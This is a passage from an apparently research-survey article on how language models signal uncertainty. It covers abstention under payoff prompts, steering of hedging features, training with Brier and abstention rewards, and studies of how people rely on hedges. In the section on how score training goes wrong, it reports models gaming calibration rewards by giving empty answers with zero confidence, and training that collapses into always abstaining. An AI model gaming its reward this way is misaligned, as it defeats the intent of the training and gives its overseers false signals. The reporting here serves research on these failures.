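Introducing a reward of 0.2 points for abstaining lowered coverage by 16 percentage points, but raising the reward to 0.8 lowered it by only another four. With the higher reward, GPT-5-mini needed to be right 90% of the time for answering to score as well as abstaining, but only 60% of its answers were right. It averaged about 0.41 points per question, roughly half of the 0.8 it would have scored by always abstaining.

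GPT-5-mini also responded oddly to more extreme payoffs. With the reward for abstaining at 0.4 points, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%. The model avoided 48.1% of its errors at the lower penalty and 47.4% at the higher one. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned one, abstaining was always the better choice, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

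The full I-CALM prompt adds five principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". They include no payoffs, yet adding them to the prompt with the 0.4 reward lowered coverage from 69% to 56%, about three times the effect of raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8. The share of errors avoided rose to 64%, but the share of correct answers the model withheld also rose, from 10% to 19%. GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so it had little chance to calculate a threshold. With more reasoning, it might respond better to the payoffs.

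#### Scores on the declined questions

Zong and colleagues required a guess even when the model abstained, so they could compare scores on declined and answered questions. With the full prompt, GPT-5-mini's guesses after abstaining were mostly wrong and mostly had scores between 0.1 and 0.4. The correct answers it gave without abstaining mostly had scores between 0.8 and 1. The two signals agree well here, but this may be partly because the model wrote "I don't know" before giving the score in the same reply, and a high score would then have seemed inconsistent.

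Asking for a score also changed when the model abstained. Under the full prompt, it answered 56% of questions when asked for a score and 25% when not, and the extra abstentions were less well chosen. A tester who collects both signals in one prompt therefore can't assume that the model would abstain on the same questions if it weren't asked for scores.

Zong and colleagues also tested whether withholding the answers with the lowest written confidence scores works as well as letting the model decide which questions to decline. They collected the scores with a plainer prompt and withheld the lowest-scoring answers until the share of questions answered matched that under the full I-CALM prompt. The figures below are the share of errors avoided minus the share of correct answers withheld, so higher is better.

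| Model | Lowest written scores withheld | Model's own abstentions, full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Llama's decisions to abstain contained a lot of information that its written confidence scores lacked. This resembles the finding that abstention depends on more than one kind of confidence, although the different prompts could also explain part of the gap.

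### A fixed cut-off on a sensible order

These results conflict less than they seem to. To abstain, a model has to rank questions by certainty and decline those below a cut-off, and it can rank them sensibly but set the cut-off too high or too low.

A model might be 95%, 85%, 70%, 55% and 30% confident in its answers to five questions and always decline the last two. Its confidence perfectly predicts which questions it declines, but it doesn't change its cut-off when the penalty changes. With a penalty of one point, the model should decline only the 30% question under the rule, so it is consistent on four questions out of five. With a penalty of three, it should also decline the 55% and 70% questions, and it is again consistent on four. With a penalty of ten, it should answer only the 95% question, and consistency falls to three out of five.

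Wang and colleagues' results fit the second half of this account because they show a cut-off that doesn't change with penalties. But the paper doesn't report whether the questions a model declined were the ones with low scores, so its choice of which to decline could have followed the scores or been random.

Kumaran and colleagues' results support the first half, though the order follows confidence much more closely than correctness. They contradict a strict version of the second half, because the cut-off moved when the prompt stated it as a confidence level. GPT-5-mini's behaviour under I-CALM supports both halves. It abstained mainly on low-scoring guesses, and its cut-off shifted when the prompt first offered a reward but hardly changed with the amount.

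Part of the explanation may be that models can compare their confidence with a stated percentage but don't convert a penalty into one. There must be more to it, because Kalai and colleagues' prompts stated the percentage outright, and their four frontier models still moved much too little, though in the right direction. Moon's smaller models hardly moved at all. A second explanation is that models react to the general tone of a prompt. Any mention of honesty, or of a reward for "I don't know", seems to encourage them to abstain, while the size of the number has little effect. The large effect of the five principles and Gemma's sensitivity to paraphrases both support this explanation.

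A fairly simple direct test would be to record a model's confidence on a set of questions, then ask them again in two runs, with the same stakes expressed as a penalty in one and as a percentage in the other. Plotting abstention against confidence for each run would show the confidence level below which the model abstains and whether it abstains more often on questions where it was less confident. None of these studies made that comparison in a single model.

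### Turning up uncertainty inside a model

Behavioural studies can show that two signals are correlated, but not whether they share a source. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for a shared source in Qwen3-4B, using the short stories in which the evidence either settles a question or leaves it open.

The study used transcoder features because single activations are hard to interpret. Each activation plays a part in many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates one component of a layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at any time. These units are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Researchers can turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes.

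Mazzaccara and colleagues searched ten middle layers for features that were more active in open stories than in settled ones and that pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". They ranked the features on both criteria and kept the top 20. The first criterion alone would have picked out the wrong features, because many were active in only one kind of story but had little effect on the wording.

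The researchers then boosted these 20 features on open stories where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

| Signal | Wrongly certain replies | Corrected by the boost | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 34 | 32 | 94% |
| Abstention | 82 | 30 | 37% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 | 0.4% |

Multiplying the uncertainty features' activity by 1.5 corrected 23 of the 34 hedging errors, and multiplying it by 2.5 corrected 32. Turning these features down on open stories that the model had hedged correctly made it drop every hedge. Turning down the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on the settled stories, and changing random features had no effect on either kind. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model asserts things plainly by default, and that it states a guess as a fact when a small group of uncertainty features is too weak to override that default.

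Hedging and abstention share some mechanisms in this model. The researchers chose the features for their effect on "might" and "could", so the 30 corrected abstentions are stronger evidence of this than the 32 corrected hedges. The confidence scores drifted downwards as the boost increased, but the model had been giving "5" an average probability of 95% on these stories, and the boost was too weak to overcome that. Saturation could explain this without a separate source of confidence, as could the ambiguity over what a 5 refers to.

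Mazzaccara and colleagues applied the boost only to stories they knew the model had got wrong, so it isn't yet a remedy for overconfidence. It might also make the model hedge when the evidence is conclusive. In a separate test on everyday possibilities, boosting the features changed "someone can start a fire" with kindling to "someone could start a fire", which adds unnecessary doubt. The effect was larger for improbable actions, so the features didn't add the same amount of doubt to everything.

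#### A single direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. Their linear feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations. Moving the activations one way along it makes the wording more doubtful, and moving them the other way makes it more assertive. Mazzaccara and colleagues regard their own result as confirming this, but it came from boosting 20 features together, which doesn't prove that a single direction controls hedging.

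Ji and colleagues found that the direction in a model's activations that controls hedging correlated only moderately with how much the model's repeated answers differed in meaning. The mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than the differences in meaning alone. For short answers, adjusting the direction reduced confident false answers by about 30%, though making a false answer sound doubtful doesn't correct it.

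#### A default of declining to answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this group, which lets the model answer. This happens when the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but not when it is about an invented person, so the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for an invented person, the model made up a sport for him.

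This circuit suggests that confident errors can arise when a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact in question, because recognising the name may be enough to switch off the default. The circuit would also weaken the link between abstention and a numeric score, since recognising a name isn't the same as estimating the chance that an answer is right. But the evidence comes from a few prompts in one old model, and the method traces an approximate copy of the model that misses part of its computation.

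The opposite defaults in Qwen3-4B and Claude 3.5 Haiku may reflect the different tasks. The stories contain all the evidence, so the model has to detect that something is missing from the text, while a question about a person tests the model's recall. The two models were also trained differently, and developers can train a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names. Testing one model on both kinds of question would show whether its default depends on the task.

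## Training models to express uncertainty

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers, and then preference training, which uses people's choices between answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths or coding problems and gets a reward for each correct result. These stages change the model's confidence, even though they usually don't reward it for showing how sure it is.

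### Side effects of ordinary post-training

Moon measured how preference training affected overconfidence in the four open model families from the threshold experiments. Overconfidence was calculated on 500 multiple-choice questions as the average token probability of the option a model chose, minus the model's accuracy. It rose in all four families between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

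Temperature scaling, which uses one number per model to make all its token probabilities more even or more extreme, easily corrected the extra confidence. Afterward, calibration error and AUROC each differed by no more than 0.016 between the two stages. Preference training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

Reinforcement learning can leave written scores with no information at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Afterwards, it gave nearly every answer a score between 90% and 100%, and the AUROC of those scores was 0.50, which is chance. The token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The model's computation still held some information about which answers were wrong, but its written scores didn't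 convey it. (The base model's scores were little better, at 0.54.)

The timing of a confidence measurement also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths in three ways: by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, by reinforcement learning on final answers, and by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities at each step. They measured confidence before, during and after the reasoning, using how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

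| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote over all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROC column shows whether confidence at the start predicted which problems the model would solve. After reinforcement learning, the model's early confidence was higher on problems it went on to fail. Its confidence over finished solutions was still useful, since keeping only the most confident 10% raised accuracy by 5.4 points. The distilled model's early confidence predicted which problems it would solve, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

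Training by imitation gave the best signal for abandoning bad solutions partway through. On one set of competition problems, stopping low-confidence solutions early raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. Two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each, and the study covers only maths and token probabilities, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The results still show that a single calibration figure for a reasoning model can miss large differences within a solution.

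### Rewarding an accurate score

Researchers have trained models to state their confidence since at least 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to do so. According to Damani and colleagues, the training target was GPT-3's measured accuracy. A fixed target goes out of date if the model keeps improving, whereas reinforcement learning can adjust the confidence scores as the answers get better.

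Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the usual reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model writes, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer at 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer at 100% loses 1. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

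The squared gap is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by writing the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for writing 70% and 0.40 for writing 100%. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of these, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question, so that the model would often be unsure. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

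| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate model to score answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

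The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and improved both calibration and ranking. On the other datasets, AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA. Calibration transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.21, which is half that of the base model but still means scores were off by about 21 points on average.

Training on maths gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.67 on maths and 0.60 elsewhere. The method also improved calibration in OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B improved less on HotpotQA, where its ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

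The trained model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before the score, but this extra reasoning accounts for only a small part of the benefit. On HotpotQA, asking for the analysis without the Brier training lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas training without the analysis gave an ECE of 0.09.

#### How score training goes wrong

A reward for calibration alone is easy to exploit. When Damani and colleagues left out the correctness term, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy was also zero, matching its stated confidence, so it got the best possible ECE and Brier score, which is zero for both.

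Some scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers even when the reward includes the correctness term. If the Brier term is replaced by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets exactly zero. A model trained with this reward stopped giving valid answers on an invented guessing task, but on HotpotQA it kept giving them and reached 59.5% accuracy, so this flaw doesn't always matter.

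Scores can also collapse to a single value. Moon used supervised fine-tuning to teach OLMo 3 7B to write a recalibrated version of its own P(True). In two of three runs, the model wrote 29% for about 99% of its answers. This improved its Brier score, because its original scores had nearly all been too high, but a score that is the same for nearly every answer can't be used to identify the wrong ones. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 14 different values.

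*CALIBER* (2026) describes how such a collapse can happen in reinforcement learning. Its method also trains the model to give a confidence score before it starts reasoning. The target for that score is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, so every attempt has the same target. If the scores barely differ between attempts, the rewards barely differ either, and training does little to move the scores towards the target.

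### Training hedges through their effect on a reader

Training a model to hedge is harder because a hedge has no agreed numeric value to compare with the truth. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid assigning one by scoring readers' forecasts instead. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

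They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on a topic. A second model merges them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears, and Llama learns to write paragraphs like the merged ones.
2. In reinforcement learning, Llama writes a paragraph, and a model standing in for the reader uses it to forecast the answer to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gives to the correct answer.

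If a reader puts 60% on 1890, the correct year, after reading a paragraph on the Forth Bridge, the reward is log 0.6, or −0.51. If the paragraph gives the year as 1889 without hedging and the reader puts only 1% on 1890, the reward is −4.6. A logarithm is safer here than in score training because it applies to the correct answer rather than the answer the model chose, so writing something deliberately wrong would lower the reward.

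In tests with human and model readers, the trained model was much better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, a task it wasn't trained on. This is some of the best evidence that confidence training can work on long answers with many claims. But the model mixes hedges such as "I am certain that" with numbers such as "I estimate a 30% chance of", so the results don't show how much the hedges contributed.

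#### Changing the hedges without training the model

Developers can also correct hedges after the model has written its answer. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* estimates how confident an answer sounds, then uses graded answers to work out how confident it should sound. If answers that sound 90% sure are right 70% of the time, the method looks up hedges that convey about 70% confidence and has another model rewrite the answer with them.

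In tests on five models and three question sets, this improved calibration by up to 58% and faithfulness by up to 66%. Both maximums came from the kind of question used for the correction. "Faithfulness" has a different meaning in that work. It measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, so it depends on the answer's correctness and not on the model's internal confidence.

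Like any recalibration, this method can't separate two answers that sounded equally sure if it starts from the original wording. It can instead base the new hedges on token probabilities or repeated sampling, so that they can include information the model's own hedges lacked.

MetaFaith (2025) changes only the prompt, so it is the easiest option to try, but Liu and Cohan's tests showed that prompting can also make a model's hedges harder to tell apart.

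### Rewarding "I don't know"

R-Tuning, an early method from 2024, teaches abstention by supervised fine-tuning. It sorts training questions by whether the model can already answer them and trains the model to express uncertainty about the ones it can't. More recent work uses reinforcement learning, which lets the developer set the penalty for an error.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) used the scoring rule behind the correctness threshold as the training reward and trained a separate model for each penalty L. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results after training on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, including its results on MedQA, whose questions are much longer patient descriptions.

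| Penalty L | Threshold | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA accuracy when answering | MedQA coverage | MedQA accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 59.3% | 76% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 75.5% | 26% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 87.0% | 6% | 85.7% |

Accuracy on answered questions stayed above the threshold in every row, on both sets. Stating the penalty in the prompt without this training had no comparable effect. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the untrained model's abstention rate on MedMCQA only from 6.6% to 5.9%. After training, the rate was 46% for the model trained with a penalty of 1 and 93% for the model trained with a penalty of 5.

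The models also abstained on questions where it made sense to do so. After training on competition maths at L = 1, Qwen3.5-4B abstained on 154 problems. The model trained without a penalty got 34% of those right, compared with 88% of all problems.

However, abstention doesn't always mean the same thing in these models. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, and 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". The prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model couldn't finish within a length limit, so many of these abstentions may indicate an unfinished search more than doubt about an answer.

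#### When a model learns to abstain always

At L = 10, the medical model abstained on more than 99% of questions. That may be close to the best it could do, because the threshold for answering is 91%, and even the model trained at L = 5, which answered only 7% of questions, got 87% of those right.

Training failed more clearly on the logic puzzles. The model trained at L = 20 abstained on every puzzle and scored zero, while the model trained at L = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle at the higher penalty. Scoring models trained at lower penalties under the higher penalty is a good way to check whether abstaining on everything is justified.

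The L = 10 model also nearly got stuck abstaining. Partway through training it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then the rate fell to about 10%. Early on, a model makes so many errors that abstaining earns more reward than answering. If it stops answering altogether, it gets no rewards for correct answers, so training can't push it back toward answering even once it has become good enough. Damani and colleagues similarly consider abstention rewards a poor fit when the aim is also to improve accuracy.

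### Training one model to follow any threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to train one model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the maths problems, choosing the penalty L at random from 0 to 10 each time. The resulting model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

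Moon used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo 3 7B to answer only if its recalibrated P(True) was above a stated threshold. The training data paired each of 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. But at 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, although lowering the threshold should never reduce the share of questions answered.

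One harmless instruction undid the training. At t = 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions with the original prompt, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A developer who tested only the original prompt would have thought the model very cautious.

Training at four thresholds instead of two helped. Coverage then fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the model did better than always abstaining when tested at two thresholds it hadn't been trained on. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, so the extra examples may explain some of the improvement. The line about brevity still returned coverage at t = 0.75 to 93%.

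It is also unclear whether the model learned anything about its own knowledge, because it didn't choose questions detectably better than a control version that Moon trained on another model's P(True) labels. It may have learned only which questions are hard for models in general. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own labels had a small advantage.

### Choosing a target and what transfers

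An abstention reward teaches the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above one threshold, while a Brier reward teaches it to estimate the probability itself. In principle, a developer can train one model to write scores and then apply any threshold to them. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their separately trained models on the maths problems. The last column shows the difference in points per hundred questions.

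| Penalty L | Scores with a threshold: right / wrong | Trained abstention: right / wrong | Advantage of trained abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | 18.6 |

The difference was small at low penalties. At L = 10, the scores did much worse because the 91% cut-off also removed many correct answers.

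Part of that loss comes from treating the scores as accurate probabilities. At L = 10, the cut-off used for L = 5 would have earned 80.9 − 58 = 22.9 points per hundred questions, compared with 16.7 for the 91% cut-off. That would have closed about a third of the gap, so choosing the cut-off on graded answers is worthwhile even after calibration training. In Moon's single runs on Qwen2.5-7B at t = 0.75, trained abstention earned 0.088 points per question, almost the same as the 0.074 from a threshold on trained scores.

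A model can look well calibrated on a new task by luck. The model Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness seemed well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100%, and its accuracy happened to be about 90%. Training on one subject can also damage answers on others. One version, which had an extra round of supervised fine-tuning before its maths training, often reasoned its way to the right answer on other subjects but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%.

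One experiment directly tests whether training a model to abstain also improves its confidence scores. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for confidence scores. The scores had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.69 after training with the Brier term. Their ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after Brier training. Learning when to abstain thus made the model's scores somewhat more informative but improved their calibration only slightly.

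None of these studies tested the reverse, whether a model trained to write good confidence scores starts abstaining on the right questions without an external threshold. They also did not measure whether training scores or abstentions improves hedges, or whether training hedges improves scores or abstentions. Mazzaccara and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests that any such benefit might be uneven, since the features behind the model's hedges had much less effect on its scores than on its abstentions.

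## How people respond to each signal

An uncertainty signal helps only if the reader notices it, interprets it as intended and acts on it. A reader may overlook even a perfectly calibrated confidence score, take 60% to mean that 60% of the answer is true, or understand the score but copy the answer anyway because they are in a hurry. ECE and AUROC don't measure any of these failures.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Checking a doubtful answer is also appropriate when the reader can't judge it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A trust rating therefore doesn't show what someone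 would do with an answer, and higher trust isn't an improvement if the answer is wrong.

### What readers infer from the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence its output conveys to readers. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

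| Model and questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the models' default explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. They had little relevant knowledge of their own. When they overruled the model on these questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

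A second set of participants read explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, were more convincing than a bare nine-word statement, but readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). The length of an answer can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its start.

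Both AUROCs are low partly because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and ranking both improved. But nobody used a model whose wording always matched, so this simulation can't show whether people would come to rely on such wording more or stop noticing it.

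Models write most answers without any hedge, so it matters how people read a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain it's". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People may rely on a plain statement without considering it certain, since someone who gives it a 78% chance of being right may still rely on it every time.

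### Whether hedges improve decisions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to hedged answers. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One group saw no hedges, and the other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

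First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. They also lowered willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but hardly changed ratings of its trustworthiness. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, and neither differed significantly from the results without hedges. Participants who had no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given how often the system was wrong.

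The first-person and impersonal hedge groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't establish that only first-person hedges work. The effect on individual answers also counts against that conclusion. The table shows participants' accuracy when the system's answer was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | System right | System wrong |
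|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| Answers in the group without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Within a group, the impersonal hedge changed people's decisions more than the first-person hedge did. The first-person group's advantage came partly from the unhedged answers, where people caught more of the system's errors than those who never saw a hedge. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made them wary of the whole system, which would also fit their reluctance to use it. These breakdowns were exploratory, so that explanation is tentative.

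The system's low accuracy also favored hedging. On the unrounded figures, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. If placed at random, such hedges would reduce people's overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. Hedges that marked the doubtful answers would do better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites another experiment in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, as one would expect if people became more cautious about everything.

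Hedges encouraged people to check answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Most participants thought the system hedged because it couldn't find or understand an answer, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or following rules about medical advice. Readers who take a hedge for a legal disclaimer have little reason to check that answer more than any other.

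### Learning from mistakes

People can also learn how much to trust a signal. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round version of the capitals game with three new groups of 25 people, who got feedback after every round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

When confident phrases always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Its decisions were 76% correct in those rounds and only 86% correct in the last 30, even though the wording always matched the answers' accuracy by then. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead. Its decisions were only 66% correct at first but recovered to 98%.

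Overconfidence therefore seems to do more lasting damage than excessive hedging. But the groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude spammers, which may also have removed people who found the signals confusing. Real users rarely get feedback after every answer, so they may learn much more slowly.

### The same hedge in another language

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual speakers did a similar task, half in English and half in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. The researchers multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident phrases by the rate at which GPT-4o was wrong when it used them.

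| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when using one | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Participants relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than in English, including hedges. Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers discount hedges in Japanese because hedging is more common there. Despite this greater reliance, the Japanese raters in Terranova and colleagues' study gave the strongest expressions lower values than other raters did, so a low rating for a phrase doesn't guarantee that people will be cautious about relying on it.

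The risk figure applies only to answers with a confident phrase. When prompted to use markers, GPT-4o hedged 59% of the time in Japanese, so at most 41% of its Japanese answers had a confident phrase, compared with 42% in English. Spread over all answers, the risk would be at most 4.8% in Japanese and about 3.1% in English. Because the Japanese figure is an upper bound, the risk could be higher or lower in Japanese than in English. The risk figure also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography trivia.

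### Percentages, labels and sources

The largest study of responses to numeric scores is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. All eight people interviewed wanted a chatbot to show its confidence, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some read it as the chance the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

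In the survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the experiment, each of 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or source icons below the answer. Others combined source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

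High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of the answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. This effect is very small for signals as far apart as 85% and 30%, and it didn't differ significantly between percentages, labels and worded confidence. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Source icons also produced more trust than percentages, but that comparison is less fair because half of the percentages were low and the icons had no low-confidence version.

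When participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust, while correctness had a huge effect. Indicators may still be useful, since a forecast adds little once the outcome is known. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 points after low confidence. Warren and colleagues argue that people judge confident errors harshly, but trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher.

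The wording affected readers much more in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment than in Warren and colleagues'. Readers in the first experiment judged 40 answers with different levels of confidence and had to give a probability each time, which would have drawn attention to the differences. Participants in the second saw only one screenshot, so they had nothing to compare it with, and they had no decision to make. Real use probably falls somewhere between the two.

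Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't reliably help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where to display uncertainty, found that marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Marking it on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking, like the interviewee who thought the system had double-checked.

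### When the system declines to answer

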